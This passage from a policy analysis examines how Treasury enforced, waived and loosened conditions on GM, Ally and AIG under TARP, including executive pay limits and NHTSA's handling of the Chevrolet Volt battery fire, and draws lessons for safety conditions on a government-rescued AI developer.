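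GM repaid the loan in April 2010 with rescue money left in an escrow account. The conditions still applied, because Treasury had set them to last as long as it held either debt or shares. After the repayment, GM could escape them only if Treasury sold its shares or agreed to a waiver.

### What Treasury's principles meant for the conditions

GAO's *TARP* (2011) lists four principles that Treasury set out in July 2009 for how it would act as an owner: exit as soon as practicable, maximise the return, make the companies stronger, and manage the stake in a hands-off, commercial manner. Under the last principle, Treasury would vote only on core matters such as choosing directors and major transactions. None of the principles mentions harm to outsiders.

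Conditions in a rescue contract end when the government's claim ends, so if the Treasury had exited GM a year sooner, the manufacturing requirement would also have ended a year sooner.

An owner that wants to maximise its return has a reason to oppose any costly condition. Some of the experts GAO interviewed did not want Treasury to let even job retention interfere with maximising its return. One disagreed and suggested counting the value of the jobs saved as part of the return. The owner of a rescued AI firm could count the value of prevented accidents in the same way.

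The Treasury's goal of strengthening GM could also give it some reason to sympathise with the company's objections to a condition. For example, GM complained that pay limits made it harder to recruit senior people.

Treasury could still enforce terms that GM had already accepted while staying out of management, because it had reserved the right to set conditions at the start. But its hands-off approach made it awkward to add conditions later. Treasury applied the principle strictly. When preparations for GM's share sale identified risks in the company's operations, officials declined to comment because they did not want to give opinions on how GM should respond. Those were business risks, but if an AI developer's government owner followed the same rule and learned of a dangerous flaw that the rescue contract did not cover, it would have to leave the matter to the firm's managers or to a regulator.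 The principle also has an advantage, since an owner that stays out of management will not press managers to skip a test.

Treasury also withheld information to protect its return. It told GAO that it would not publish the components of the companies' regular reports because some of the information could help competitors and so reduce what taxpayers recovered. An official overseeing a rescued AI firm could use the same argument to keep a failed safety test secret.

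It is harder to establish how strictly Treasury enforced the conditions. By November 2009, its auto team had shrunk from 12 professional staff to four and mainly monitored financial indicators such as cash flow and market share. GAO did not independently check how Treasury enforced the reporting requirements.

### Early exit against maximum return

In November 2010, GM held an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of the new company's shares to the public. Treasury sold 412 million of its 912 million shares at $33 each and received $13.5 billion after fees. Its holding fell to 33.3%.

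The break-even price is the share price at which the government recovers all it put in. GAO put it at about $45 before the IPO and just over $54 afterwards. It rose because each share sold at a loss leaves more for the remaining shares to recover. If an owner with N shares and a break-even price P sells n of them at a lower price p, the new break-even price is

P + n(P − p) ÷ (N − n).

Before the IPO, P was $40.7 billion divided by 912 million shares, or $44.6. Treasury sold 412 million shares in the IPO for about $32.8 each after fees, $11.8 less than P. Spreading that shortfall over the remaining 500 million shares adds about $9.7 to P, raising it to $54.3.

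The table shows the calculation through Treasury's later sale to GM. The 2012 rows include dividends and interest as recoveries, but GAO left them out of the 2010 figures.

| | Shares held | Still to recover | Break-even price | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2010 IPO | 912 million | $40.7 billion | $45 | $33 (IPO price) |
| After the 2010 IPO | 500 million | $27.0 billion | $54 | $34.19 (first day's close) |
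| Before the 2012 buyback | 500 million | $26.3 billion | $53 | $25.49 |
| After the 2012 buyback | 300 million | $20.8 billion | $69 | $27.60 (next day, midday) |

GAO concluded that exiting early and maximizing the return were both reasonable goals but could conflict. Analysts expected GM's shares to reach $37 to $50 over roughly the next 6 to 18 months, which gave Treasury a reason to wait if it wanted the best return. Treasury officials said they had no strict formula for balancing the goals, and the Treasury secretary decided how many shares to sell.

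Treasury did have financial reasons for selling early. Ford's shares had risen almost 50% since the end of August, which suggested that investors wanted shares in car companies. The old GM's bondholders were also about to receive 10% of the new company, and might have pushed the price down by selling. The analysts' optimism turned out to be wrong, and in this case selling early was also the better investment. If Treasury had kept the 412 million shares until the day of the 2012 deal, they would have been worth about $3.1 billion less than at the IPO price.

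Treasury could sell GM shares again from May 2011, when a 180-day restriction ended, but it sold none for another 19 months. Krisher reports in *Federal government to sell GM shares* that the government balked at further sales as the share price fell. Because GM's conditions lasted as long as Treasury held its stake, this reluctance to take a loss prolonged them, although the conflict between repayment and enforcement would lead one to expect the opposite.

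### The buyback and the waived terms

On December 18, 2012, GM agreed to buy 200 million of Treasury's 500.1 million shares for $5.5 billion, or $27.50 each, which was 7.9% above that day's close. Treasury agreed to announce that it would sell the rest within 12 to 15 months, market conditions permitting. General Motors' *Form 8-K UST Treasury Stock* (2012), a filing with the US securities regulator, contains the signed letter and lists each term Treasury gave up. Most came from the 2009 credit agreement.

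| Term | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Credit agreement, 5.27 | "Vitality Commitment" (apparently US manufacturing) | Waived |
| Credit agreement, 5.17 | Aircraft | Waived |
| Credit agreement, 5.20 | Internal controls, record-keeping and additional reporting | Waived |
| Credit agreement, 5.25 | Inspection of property and books; discussions | Waived |
| Credit agreement, 5.2 | Notices and reporting | Waived |
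| Credit agreement, 5.21 | "Waivers" | Waived |
| Stockholders' agreement, 5.4(a) | Treasury's right to information | Waived |
| Credit agreement, 5.16 | Executive pay | Kept until exit |

The letter does not explain what the "Vitality Commitment" was. Krisher and trade-press accounts report that the deal ended the manufacturing requirement, and none of the other waived sections fits that description.

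The waivers were formally part of the bargain. The letter first describes the share sale, then lists further promises the parties made "in further consideration" of it. In contract law, consideration is what each side gives in return for what it gets. Besides paying for the shares, GM lifted some restrictions on how Treasury could sell its remaining shares.

It is much less certain that the waivers raised the price, because the letter gives no separate value for them. GM paid $2.01 a share more than the market price, or $402 million in all. That premium is a rough guide to what GM might have paid for everything other than the shares, but it could be too low, because a seller of such a large block might otherwise have had to accept less than the market price.

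GM probably cared more about Treasury's promise to leave than about the waived terms. The company's finance chief said its market research suggested that government involvement had affected sales. *GM Buyback of U.S. Treasury Stake Removing Yoke of 'Government Motors'* (Amend, 2012) reports analysts' speculation that the expected government sell-off had kept the share price down. General Motors' *Reg FD Analyst Presentations*, a later summary for investors, lists this "overhang" among the year's problems that the company had addressed.

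Treasury also gained from the announcement. By midday on December 19 the share price had reached $27.60, which made Treasury's remaining 300 million shares worth about $630 million more than the day before, a gain larger than the premium. An owner that strongly wanted to be repaid would have had good reason to make this deal even if GM had not asked for any waivers.

### How much the waived terms had cost GM

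GM told Krisher that it already exceeded the manufacturing requirement and would keep doing so for the foreseeable future. According to Amend, the company estimated that it was 7% above the requirement. If GM measured that against the 90% minimum, it was building about 96% of what its business plan had projected. GM had sold its own aircraft and sometimes chartered jets, and it had no plans to buy any. It described the waived rights as mostly "administrative".

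GM had an interest in making the concessions look small, but the figures are plausible. If they are right, the condition was costing GM little or nothing at the time, so the waiver is weak evidence that Treasury sacrificed a costly condition for money. The condition still had some value as insurance, because a minimum level of US production matters most in a slump, when a company wants to close factories. Treasury gave up that protection for the rest of its time as an owner.

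The pay limits make a useful comparison because GM did complain about them. Treasury granted exceptions over the years but did not formally abolish the limits. If Treasury had decided which conditions to waive based on repayment, the pay limits should have been among the first to go. However, Treasury may not have had the choice, because Congress had written pay rules into the law that created TARP, while the manufacturing requirement was in the contract. This would be a reason to put a safety condition for a rescued AI developer into legislation, so that the office selling the shares cannot waive it.

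Losing the right to information seems more serious than losing the jet ban. GAO had reported that GM had to supply Treasury with financial statements, budgets and other information as long as Treasury owned at least 10% of its common stock. Treasury gave up this right even though it still owned about 19% after the buyback. It also waived the section on internal controls, which appears to be the one that obliged GM to document its compliance with the pay rules, although the pay limits stayed in force.

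Enforcement of the pay limits may not have suffered, because a separate Treasury official reviewed executives' pay. A safety condition that depended entirely on the contract would have no such backup. The developer would still have to test its models, but the government would have no right to see the results.

Treasury may have had an innocent reason for giving up the information. Securities law restricts investors from selling shares while they hold important information that the public lacks, and Treasury was about to sell 300 million shares. Knowing less about GM would have made the sale easier. The same problem would be acute at a publicly traded AI developer, where a failed test of a major model could move the share price. A government preparing to sell its stake might prefer that someone else receive the results.

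Treasury did not mention the waivers in its announcement, *Treasury Announces Intent to Fully Exit GM Investment* (2012). GM's press release had one sentence about Treasury relinquishing "certain governance rights". The full list of waivers became public because GM, as a listed company, filed the letter with the regulator. A privately held AI developer might never have to disclose such a letter.

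### Direct ownership and the AIG trust

Assistant Secretary Timothy Massad signed the letter for Treasury. In the same document, he was selling shares on behalf of Treasury as GM's largest shareholder and giving up conditions that Treasury had imposed as GM's lender. A trust like the one that held the government's AIG shares would have made this kind of exchange harder.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had required the AIG trust as a condition of its loans. The preferred shares in the trust carried 77.9% of the votes, and the trustees could not be employees of Treasury or the New York Fed, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Brown and Clowers, 2009). Any proceeds belonged to the government's general fund.

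Treasury did not use a trust for GM because it believed the law forbade one. It had acquired the shares through TARP, and the TARP law put such assets under the Treasury secretary's supervision. Officials reasoned that the secretary could not exercise that authority if independent trustees managed the shares. The New York Fed had made its own loan to AIG and did not face this restriction.

The Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored TARP, recommended placing the government's stakes in the car companies in a trust to protect the investment from outside pressure. Members of Congress also introduced bills that would have required a trust for large TARP holdings. Treasury told GAO that its existing approach was sufficient for the time being.

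Brown and Clowers found advantages in both direct ownership and a trust. With direct ownership, the government keeps the most control and can manage all its holdings as a single portfolio, but it is exposed to political pressure. A trust separates ownership from regulation. It also reduces political pressure and the suspicion that officials are acting for political reasons or on inside information from regulators, but the government gives up most of its control and much of its accountability for how the investment is managed. Both arrangements need staff who understand the company.

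When GM wanted to close many of its dealerships to cut costs, members of Congress frequently called Treasury to object. Congress then passed a law requiring arbitration for dealers who had lost their contracts. GM finished 2010 with 4,458 US dealers, above its target of 3,605. Its officials attributed the gap partly to the company's own decisions and partly to the arbitration. Placing Treasury's shares in a trust would have spared it some of the calls, but trustees could not have stopped Congress from passing the law.

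The AIG trust was also less independent than its structure suggests. The trustees needed the New York Fed's approval and had to consult Treasury before voting or selling the shares. Treasury separately held AIG preferred stock, in which it had invested $43.2 billion by the end of September 2009.

Even so, a similar trust could have changed GM's negotiations in 2012. If trustees had held the shares while Treasury kept the credit agreement, GM would have had to negotiate the price with the trustees and the waivers with Treasury. The trustees could not have offered to lift the manufacturing requirement to get a better price. Treasury might still have lifted it, since the government would have received the money either way, but it would have had to decide separately and defend the decision without pointing to a successful share sale.

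### The exit and the loss

Treasury sold its last GM shares in December 2013, about a year after the buyback, and the pay limits ended with its ownership. It reported a loss of about $11.2 billion, or 23% of the $49.5 billion it had invested. That figure does not count the jobs saved, and Treasury had defended the rescue of the car industry by citing independent estimates that it helped save more than a million. The premium GM paid in 2012 was less than 4% of the loss, so Treasury could have given it up to keep every condition until its final sale, with much the same financial result.

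## Pay limits at GM, Ally and AIG, 2009 to 2014

When Treasury waived most of GM's conditions in 2012, it kept the limits on executive pay. By then it had been weakening those limits for more than two years, at GM and other rescued companies. The first official in charge of the limits told Congress that his most important task was getting the companies to repay the government. His account is probably the most direct evidence from the American rescues that the government weakened a condition in order to be repaid.

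Most of the details come from the Special Inspector General for TARP (SIGTARP), a federal watchdog that interviewed the officials and executives involved and published three critical reports.

### What the limits required and why

In January 2009, New York's comptroller announced that Wall Street firms, including some that had taken TARP money, had paid $18.4 billion in bonuses for 2008. A week later, President Obama said that top executives at the companies receiving the most aid would be paid no more than $500,000 in cash, with anything further in stock they could not sell until the company had repaid the government. Congress then tightened the law on bonuses, and in June Treasury created the Office of the Special Master for TARP Executive Compensation. Kenneth Feinberg ran it until September 2010, when Patricia Geoghegan succeeded him as acting Special Master.

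SIGTARP's *The Special Master’s Determinations for Executive Compensation of Companies Receiving Exceptional Assistance* (2012) describes a narrow job. The Special Master set individual pay for the five senior executives and the next 20 highest earners at seven companies: AIG, Bank of America, Citigroup, GM, Chrysler, and the car lenders Ally and Chrysler Financial. Feinberg adopted three guidelines:

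- total pay should generally not exceed the median for similar jobs at similar companies;
- cash salary should not exceed $500,000 a year without "good cause";
- the rest should come in company stock.

Neither the law nor Treasury's rule contained the $500,000 figure, so it bound Feinberg only as far as he chose.

The stock came in two forms. Executives owned "stock salary" as soon as they received it and could generally cash it in over three years, starting two years after receiving it, whether or not the company had repaid. To earn long-term restricted stock, they had to meet performance targets and stay at the company, and they could cash it in only 25% at a time, as the company repaid each 25% of its TARP money. The law capped restricted stock at a third of total pay. Much of the stock did not depend on repayment, so Feinberg's version was looser than the president's from the start.

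The pay limits were meant to discourage excessive risk-taking as well as to save money. Timothy Geithner, then Treasury secretary, said that pay had played a material role in the financial crisis by encouraging such risks. A trader who gets a cash bonus for this year's profits keeps it even if the same bets fail next year, and when a large financial company fails, many outsiders lose money too. Stock that the trader has to hold for years gives them a reason to care about later losses. In this respect, the pay limits were closer to a safety condition than GM's manufacturing or aircraft rules were. But they were also a response to public anger, and a high salary does outsiders little harm unless it changes how the executive runs the company.

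Treasury's rule told the Special Master to weigh six principles:

- pay should not encourage excessive risks that could threaten the company's value;
- it should let the company compete and keep talented people, so that it could eventually repay TARP;
- it should strike a suitable balance between salary and short- and long-term incentives;
- an appropriate part of it should depend on performance;
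- it should match pay for similar roles at similar companies;
- it should reflect what the employee contributes to the company's value.

An official could refuse a large cash salary because it encouraged risk, or allow it because the company needed the employee to help it repay the government. Feinberg called the six principles inherently inconsistent, and the rule let him decide how much weight to give each. Even the principle about risk protects the company's value, and with it the government's stake, and none of the six mentions losses to anyone else.

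### Feinberg's account of the pressure

In January 2012, SIGTARP concluded that Feinberg could not effectively rein in excessive pay because repayment was his most important goal. Feinberg had described the goal similarly in October 2010, when he testified that Congress, Geithner and the administration had all made clear that "the single most important thing I could do" was to get the seven companies to repay. He meant this as a measure of success, since three of them had already repaid. SIGTARP's *Treasury Significantly Loosened Executive Pay Limits Resulting in Excessive Pay* (2014) also quotes his book *Who Gets What*, in which he recalls Geithner telling him to set pay to make quick repayment as likely as possible.

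Feinberg told SIGTARP that he came under pressure every day to soften his position. The companies warned that their executives would quit, and Treasury officials reminded him how much the companies owed. In his book, he wrote that every company and much of Treasury cited repayment when they urged him to be generous. But he also told SIGTARP that nobody overruled his decisions.

These statements are compatible, because nobody needed to overrule an official whose instructions already put repayment first. A researcher who looked only for orders to relax the limits would probably have found none and might have concluded that the office was independent.

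Senior Treasury officials intervened in pay decisions at only one company, AIG, which had received the largest rescue and owed the government $69.8 billion at the time. They told Feinberg to be careful, because Treasury did not want AIG to "go belly up", and they considered the pay small compared with the government's exposure. The 13 AIG employees whose 2009 pay Feinberg set were due about $57 million in all, including payments promised under older contracts, which was 0.08% of the debt. An official who cared only about repayment would have approved all of it if doing so raised the expected recovery by a tenth of one percent.

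AIG made this argument openly. It had asked for cash raises of 20% to 129% for one group of employees and 84% to 550% for another. Its chief executive, Robert Benmosche, recalled warning an official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York: "If you want to get your money back, you had better fix this."

Feinberg resisted much of the pressure over pay at AIG. He turned down the company's proposed raises and froze the salaries of five people in the unit whose losses had contributed to the rescue. In 2009, only one of 13 people at AIG, Benmosche, got an exception to the cash limit. That was a lower rate than at GM, Ally or Chrysler Financial, even though the pressure was heaviest over AIG. However, Benmosche's $3 million was the largest cash salary Feinberg approved at any company.

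Treasury officials had more influence over the form of the pay. For six AIG employees, they helped design a "phantom" stock that tracked the value of four AIG subsidiaries instead of the whole company. Paying in stock was meant to make executives share the losses from risk-taking, but SIGTARP pointed out that the phantom stock might not reflect the losses in AIG's trading unit. Feinberg approved it in October 2009, citing AIG's need to keep staff. In December he replaced it with ordinary AIG shares at AIG's request, after Benmosche complained that the phantom stock would set the subsidiaries against each other.

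### Counting the exceptions

SIGTARP counted the cash salaries above $500,000 every year, but the totals cover different groups because some companies left the scheme. The last column of the table gives the count for the three companies that stayed longest.

| Year | Companies covered | Above $500,000, all companies | Above $500,000, AIG, GM and Ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7 | 10 of 137 (7%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |
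| 2010 | 5 | 22 of 121 (18%) | 14 of 72 (19%) |
| 2011 | 4 | 22 of 98 (22%) | 22 of 73 (30%) |
| 2012 | 3 | 23 of 69 (33%) | 23 of 69 (33%) |
| 2013 | 2 | 16 of 47 (34%) | AIG had left |

The total number of exceptions stayed at 22 in 2011 only because Chrysler Financial had left. Exceptions at the other three companies rose from 14 to 22. Chrysler Financial had received eight in 2010 because it was closing down and had no stock to offer, so it could keep people only by paying them cash. The total fell to 16 in 2013 because AIG had left too.

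GM and Ally alone had 5 exceptions among 43 people in 2009, 9 among 49 in 2010, 17 among 50 in 2011 and 16 among 47 in 2013. SIGTARP is right that the number tripled between 2009 and 2013. Its claim that Treasury loosened the limits "year after year" fits cash salaries less well, because the share of people with exceptions was 34% in both 2011 and 2013. The rise began under Feinberg and continued in Geoghegan's first round of decisions, so one official's leniency does not explain it.

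The standard for an exception was loose from early on. In February 2010, Feinberg's staff told GM that up to five people could earn more than $500,000 and let the company choose them. SIGTARP found that nine GM packages exceeded the limit that year. In 2011, the office justified several exceptions with the words "No Change" or "Critical to Turnaround". By June 2013, its written procedures said only that cash salaries should "in most cases" not exceed $500,000 and no longer mentioned good cause.

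The ceiling also became something of a target. In 2013, 42 of the 47 people under the limits at GM and Ally received at least $450,000 in cash. Some Citigroup employees' salaries even rose under the limits in 2009, because they had been earning about $200,000 plus large cash bonuses that Feinberg no longer allowed.

In 2012, Treasury also approved all 18 raises that the three remaining companies proposed, at a cost of $6.2 million, according to SIGTARP's *Treasury Continues Approving Excessive Pay for Top Executives at Bailed-Out Companies* (2013). One of them, worth $200,000, went to an employee of Ally's mortgage subsidiary weeks before the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy. After SIGTARP criticised these decisions, Treasury refused raises to six people in 2013, three at GM and three at Ally. It still approved all nine raises that GM requested for people already subject to the limits, worth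 $3 million in total.

The largest change was to restricted stock, which typically made up a third of pay at GM and Ally in 2009. Treasury removed it from all Ally packages in 2012, restored it at an effective rate of 5% in 2013 and removed it again in 2014. Benmosche's total package at AIG stayed at $10.5 million from 2009 to 2011, but the restricted part fell from $3.5 million to zero. Treasury also let GM and Ally executives cash in their stock salary a year earlier, saying that the companies had begun to repay, although some of those repayments were Treasury's own sales of shares at a loss.

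The wish to be repaid is a poor explanation for the loss of restricted stock, because an owner that wanted its money back had good reason to keep the only part of an executive's pay that depended on repayment. Geoghegan said that restricted stock did not suit people who were near retirement or might lose their jobs in a restructuring. Ally had given the same reason, but SIGTARP found that only three of the Ally employees affected in 2012 worked at the bankrupt subsidiary. After a few years, the office may have become used to working from the companies' proposals. In that case, the wish to be repaid would have started the habit of making exceptions but would not have been the reason for each one.

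### Treasury's defence

Treasury disputed much of the criticism. In 2012, it accepted two of SIGTARP's three recommendations, those on recording its reasons and its market data. It accepted none in 2013. In 2014, it did not clearly agree to any and complained of inaccuracies and omissions.

Its officials treated the median as a benchmark that an individual's pay could exceed. Feinberg called it an "obvious" starting point, and his office argued that a lower target would have put the companies at a disadvantage. Kevin Murphy, an economist who advised the office, suggested that even the median might be too low to attract executives to a troubled company. Geoghegan said that almost all the GM employees who received raises in 2013 were below the median. If the median was a benchmark, about half the people should have been above it. SIGTARP found about 63% above it in 2012, which clearly favoured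 the executives but was far from what one would expect if officials had abandoned the benchmark.

Treasury could also show that it was still restricting pay. Geithner refused when GM's chief executive, Dan Akerson, asked him to free the company from the limits. Treasury's own figures for 2013 show that total cash pay for the top employees fell by 31% from the year before at both GM and Ally. The whole fall came from people who had just entered the top 25. Their cash pay dropped by 57% at GM and 63% at Ally, while people who were already in the group kept the same cash salaries. Part of the drop might have happened without the limits, since an unusually large bonus can put someone in the top 25. Even so, the limits seem to have cut newcomers' cash pay substantially, which is evidence against the idea that Treasury had stopped enforcing them.

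Treasury mainly argued that the companies needed competent managers to repay. Geoghegan told Congress in February 2013 that the government had recovered all $182 billion in assistance to AIG plus $22.7 billion, and that her office aimed for results like this when it set pay. Feinberg added in a letter that exceptions should become more frequent as market conditions changed. SIGTARP replied that a median already moves with the market. AIG's recovery does not show that the exceptions helped, because nobody knows how the company would have done under stricter limits.

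The companies had exaggerated the danger of losing people. Feinberg told a congressional panel that, despite the warnings, 85% of the executives whose pay he set were still at their companies. But that figure covers only five of the companies and excludes executives who left before his first decisions, including 12 of AIG's top 25. AIG then lost five of the remaining 13. A GM executive also told SIGTARP that some candidates for finance chief did not interview because of the pay rules. Feinberg's office could not easily tell which warnings were real, because it relied on the companies to justify their requests.

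SIGTARP's most frequent objection in 2014 is weaker. It argued that repayment could not justify generous pay at GM and Ally because neither was repaying in full. But Treasury's shares in both companies could still gain or lose value, so even facing an $11 billion loss on GM, Treasury had as much reason to want good managers as an owner expecting a profit.

### Repaying to escape the limits

Citigroup and Bank of America freed themselves entirely from the limits in December 2009, two months after Feinberg's first decisions, by repaying the assistance that had put them under his authority. Citigroup's chief executive told SIGTARP that escaping the pay restrictions was one motive. A former Bank of America executive called pay a major factor and said the bank did everything possible to escape the rules. Sheila Bair, who headed the federal agency that insures bank deposits, worried that Citigroup's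 request to end its asset guarantee was "all about compensation".

Pay at Bank of America rose after the exit. Feinberg had approved $19.3 million in long-term restricted stock for 13 people there, but four of the bank's executive officers then received $35.7 million in long-term awards.

In this case a strict condition helped the government get its money back sooner. SIGTARP later argued that Treasury had removed a reason for Ally to repay when it loosened the company's pay limits. A rescuer that wants a quick exit might therefore enforce an unpopular condition firmly. But the condition speeds up repayment only because repayment ends it, and a rescued AI developer could also escape a 60-day test by repaying.

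None of the companies planned to keep all of Feinberg's practices after leaving the bailout program, and he did not expect them to. He thought any lasting effect would come from regulators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered several agencies to write rules on risky incentive pay at financial institutions, including those that owed the government no money.

### How far the evidence applies to safety conditions

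A rescued AI developer could easily repeat the companies' tactics and request exceptions under a standard as vague as "good cause". If the office deciding those requests also had instructions to secure repayment, it would be in much the same position as Feinberg's office.

It would probably be more tempting to relax a release hold than a pay limit. Enforcing a pay limit saves a company money, and the company loses value only if good managers leave or work less hard as a result. Treasury softened the pay limits to avoid a loss that might never have happened, whereas a release hold almost certainly reduces revenue. The 2013 exceptions at GM and Ally exceeded the cash limit by a total of $3.6 million, while the three-month hold in the earlier example cost an AI developer $1.75 billion, almost 500 times as much.

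The harm at stake was also far smaller, which is the main reason for caution. Paying a GM executive an extra $100,000 in cash endangered almost nobody. B in the earlier formula was close to zero, so even an official who put a very high weight on safety might have approved the salary. The exceptions show that repayment can outweigh a condition when waiving it does little harm. An official who grants such exceptions might still refuse to let a developer release a model that had failed a test of whether it helps people make weapons.

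Public attention probably made the pay limits stricter. Feinberg published his decisions online and told SIGTARP that political perception "very much" played a role in them. When Chrysler Financial asked for 20% raises in 2010 and got 10%, its executives attributed the difference to public perception. Far fewer people could judge whether an AI developer deserved an exemption for a "minor update" than could judge a pay raise, and the government might not publish the decision.

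SIGTARP could document the weakening because anyone with the pay decisions could count the salaries above $500,000. A safety condition could be checked the same way if the government published how many models the developer had released before completing the required tests, with the reason for each exception. The government could also let an independent regulator decide the exceptions. Unlike Feinberg, the regulator would have no instructions about repayment.

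## Safety enforcement against firms the government owns

Federal car-safety law applied to GM whoever owned it, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, enforced that law. Formally, NHTSA was independent of the Treasury and had no interest in repayment, but its head and the Treasury secretary both worked for President Obama, who presented GM's recovery as one of his main achievements. If NHTSA enforced the law less strictly against GM while the government held shares, then taking safety decisions away from the Treasury protects the public less than the earlier formula implies.

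Critics twice suspected NHTSA of being lenient with GM, over a battery fire in a GM electric car in 2011 and over a faulty ignition switch that GM recalled in 2014.

### The Chevrolet Volt fire

The Volt ran on a large lithium-ion battery, with a small petrol engine to recharge it. On May 12, 2011, a contractor in Wisconsin crashed one sideways into a pole for NHTSA's safety ratings. According to Smith (2012), *Chevrolet Volt Battery Incident Overview Report*, a stiffening beam under the driver's seat pierced the battery and broke its cooling system. The contractor then rotated the car in four quarter turns, a standard check for leaks, and conductive coolant ran over the battery's electronics. Nobody noticed, and the Volt earned five stars. The contractor parked it outside, where it burned three weeks later along with three cars beside it.

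Most of the dates below come from *Statement of the Honorable David L. Strickland* (2012), his testimony to Congress as head of NHTSA.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 6, 2011 | The contractor finds the burned cars; NHTSA and GM learn of the fire the same day |
| July | A fire investigator concludes that the Volt most likely started it |
| August | NHTSA and GM take the battery apart and find the damage |
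| September 21 | NHTSA repeats the crash; the beam misses the battery and nothing burns |
| November 11 | Bloomberg News reports the fire, and NHTSA responds |
| Mid-November | NHTSA deliberately damages three batteries |
| November 24 | One of the three catches fire and burns down a shed |
| November 25 | NHTSA opens a formal investigation |
| December 22 | NHTSA crashes a reinforced Volt; nothing burns |
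| January 5, 2012 | GM announces a free modification for cars already built |
| January 20 | NHTSA closes the investigation |

GM kept selling the Volt while NHTSA kept the fire from the public for 158 days and then spent 56 days on a formal investigation. In the hearing record in the House Oversight Committee's *Volt Vehicle Fire* (2012), GM's chief executive, Dan Akerson, guessed that 2,000 or 3,000 Volts were on the road at the time of the fire. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2011), the notice that opened the investigation, estimated the number of cars at 5,000, so perhaps 2,000 people bought a Volt without knowing that one had burned.

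Strickland pointed out that NHTSA rarely opens a formal investigation without reports of trouble on the road, and that it had none here. Opening one anyway is some evidence of strictness, but by then NHTSA would have found it hard not to investigate. The press had published the story two weeks earlier, and one of the agency's own test batteries had burned down a shed the day before the investigation opened.

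The engineering work looks thorough. In December NHTSA tested three more batteries to separate the possible causes. One had not been struck, but it caught fire six days after engineers released coolant into it, turned it over and created a short circuit. This suggested that leaking coolant could be dangerous even without a crushed cell. Besides strengthening the car's structure, GM's modification covered this risk by adding a sensor that detects a loss of coolant and stops the battery from recharging.

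NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2012), the closing notice, lists 14,735 affected cars and no fires in customers' cars. It adds that closing the case is not a finding that no safety defect exists. GM carried out the modification as a "customer satisfaction" programme and so avoided a formal recall, which would have imposed stricter requirements. Friedman (2014), then NHTSA's acting head, explained to Congress in *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* that a carmaker that recalls a car must tell owners in writing that it has a safety defect, and then report for six quarters how many cars it has repaired. Accepting the voluntary programme probably helped GM more than anything else NHTSA did in the case. However, GM also offered every owner a loan car and offered to buy the Volt back.

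### The charge of conflict and the replies

Two days before NHTSA closed the case, Republican staff published their charges in the House Oversight Committee's *Government Motors* (2012). They asked whether the administration was "too heavily invested in the success of GM to be an effective regulator" (quoted in Bloomberg News' *Volt Delay Shows Unnatural Obama GM Ties, Republicans Say*). They also suggested that GM may have received "special deference" as "a ward of the state" (according to AP's *House Committee Questions Volt Safety Probe*).

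At the hearing on January 25, Jim Jordan, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, raised four points with Strickland. NHTSA had said nothing about the fire until a reporter found the story. Strickland had testified to the same subcommittee in October without mentioning it. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, had declared the Volt safe in early December, while the formal investigation was still open. And NHTSA seemed to have dealt with complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyotas much faster and more publicly.

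Strickland answered that his engineers needed every day of the delay to find out what had happened. At first they could not rule out arson or a fault in one of the other cars, which explains the delay through June and part of July. By August they had a pierced battery to examine, but they still could not explain exactly how it had started the fire or how likely another one was.

He was less convincing about the law. He agreed with Dennis Kucinich, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, that NHTSA has no legal duty to publicise an isolated incident before it finds an unreasonable risk. Later he told Darrell Issa, the full committee's Republican chairman, that announcing a problem before such a decision would be "frankly illegal". Yet NHTSA could evidently discuss an unfinished inquiry when it had a reason to, since it had helped Bloomberg News get its facts right on November 11, two weeks before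 it opened the formal investigation.

A better defence is that the danger to drivers was small. As Akerson put it, a driver has three weeks to get out of the car. The people at risk were mostly those who handle wrecks, such as tow-truck operators and salvage yards, and they had the most to gain from an early warning. According to Smith, NHTSA worked with the National Fire Protection Association on guidance for them in November 2011, five months after the fire. The delay may have done little harm. John German, an engineer who testified for a clean-transport research group, said salvage yards already knew from hybrid cars to disconnect or discharge the battery. But GM itself had no formal procedure for draining batteries after customers' crashes, according to AP's *U.S. Regulator*.

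The Volt's clean record on the road, which witnesses also emphasized, was weaker evidence of its safety than they implied. German cited an average of 287,000 vehicle fires a year among about 250 million American vehicles. At that rate, 5,000 cars would have about six fires a year from all causes, and new cars presumably have fewer. A fleet of that size could go several months without a fire even if its batteries were somewhat more dangerous than petrol tanks.

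The comparison with Toyota was not a fair test either. The Toyota complaints concerned cars that people were driving, while GM's car burned weeks after a government crash test. No other company had a case like that, so nobody could say how long NHTSA would have kept quiet about a similar fire in a Ford. Strickland said that NHTSA follows the same process for every carmaker but that each technical problem is different, and Jordan treated this as an admission that GM had received special treatment. Issa came closest to a useful test when he asked for evidence of how often NHTSA takes six months after a known catastrophic event. With that figure for every carmaker, his committee could have checked whether GM's case was unusual.

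Kucinich (2012), in *Opening Statement*, said the committee had seen "no evidence" that politics had guided NHTSA's decisions. He noted that Republicans had criticised the Transportation Department at two earlier hearings for regulating too strictly. But at the hearing he conceded that June to November seemed a long time. Strickland testified under oath that nobody in the administration had asked him to withhold anything. Akerson denied any contact with the White House about the fire. He had spoken that week to Timothy Massad, who managed Treasury's GM shares, but said he had only mentioned that he was about to testify.

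These denials deserve some weight, although they address only explicit orders. David Strickland, the head of NHTSA, would not have needed an order to know that the president wanted the Volt to succeed. But nobody has shown that Strickland received instructions like those that Feinberg described about repayment.

### Repayment, electric cars and fuel economy

The government's wish to recover its money is a poor explanation for the silence. Treasury held 500 million GM shares, so a one-dollar fall in the share price would have cost it $500 million on paper, but the Volt was a very small part of GM's business. If prompt disclosure had lost GM 5,000 sales of a $40,000 car, GM's revenue would have fallen by $200 million. Treasury's part of that would have been $53 million using the 26.5% holding that AP reports, or $64 million using Bloomberg News's figure of 32%. Treasury still had about $26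 billion to recover. It sold no GM shares in 2011, so it had no sale to protect that year.

Treasury could have lost far more if a Volt had burned in a customer's garage in September and the public had then learned that NHTSA and GM had known of the danger since June. Investors would probably have punished the whole company. An owner who cared only about repayment, but thought a few months ahead, had some reason to prefer an early announcement.

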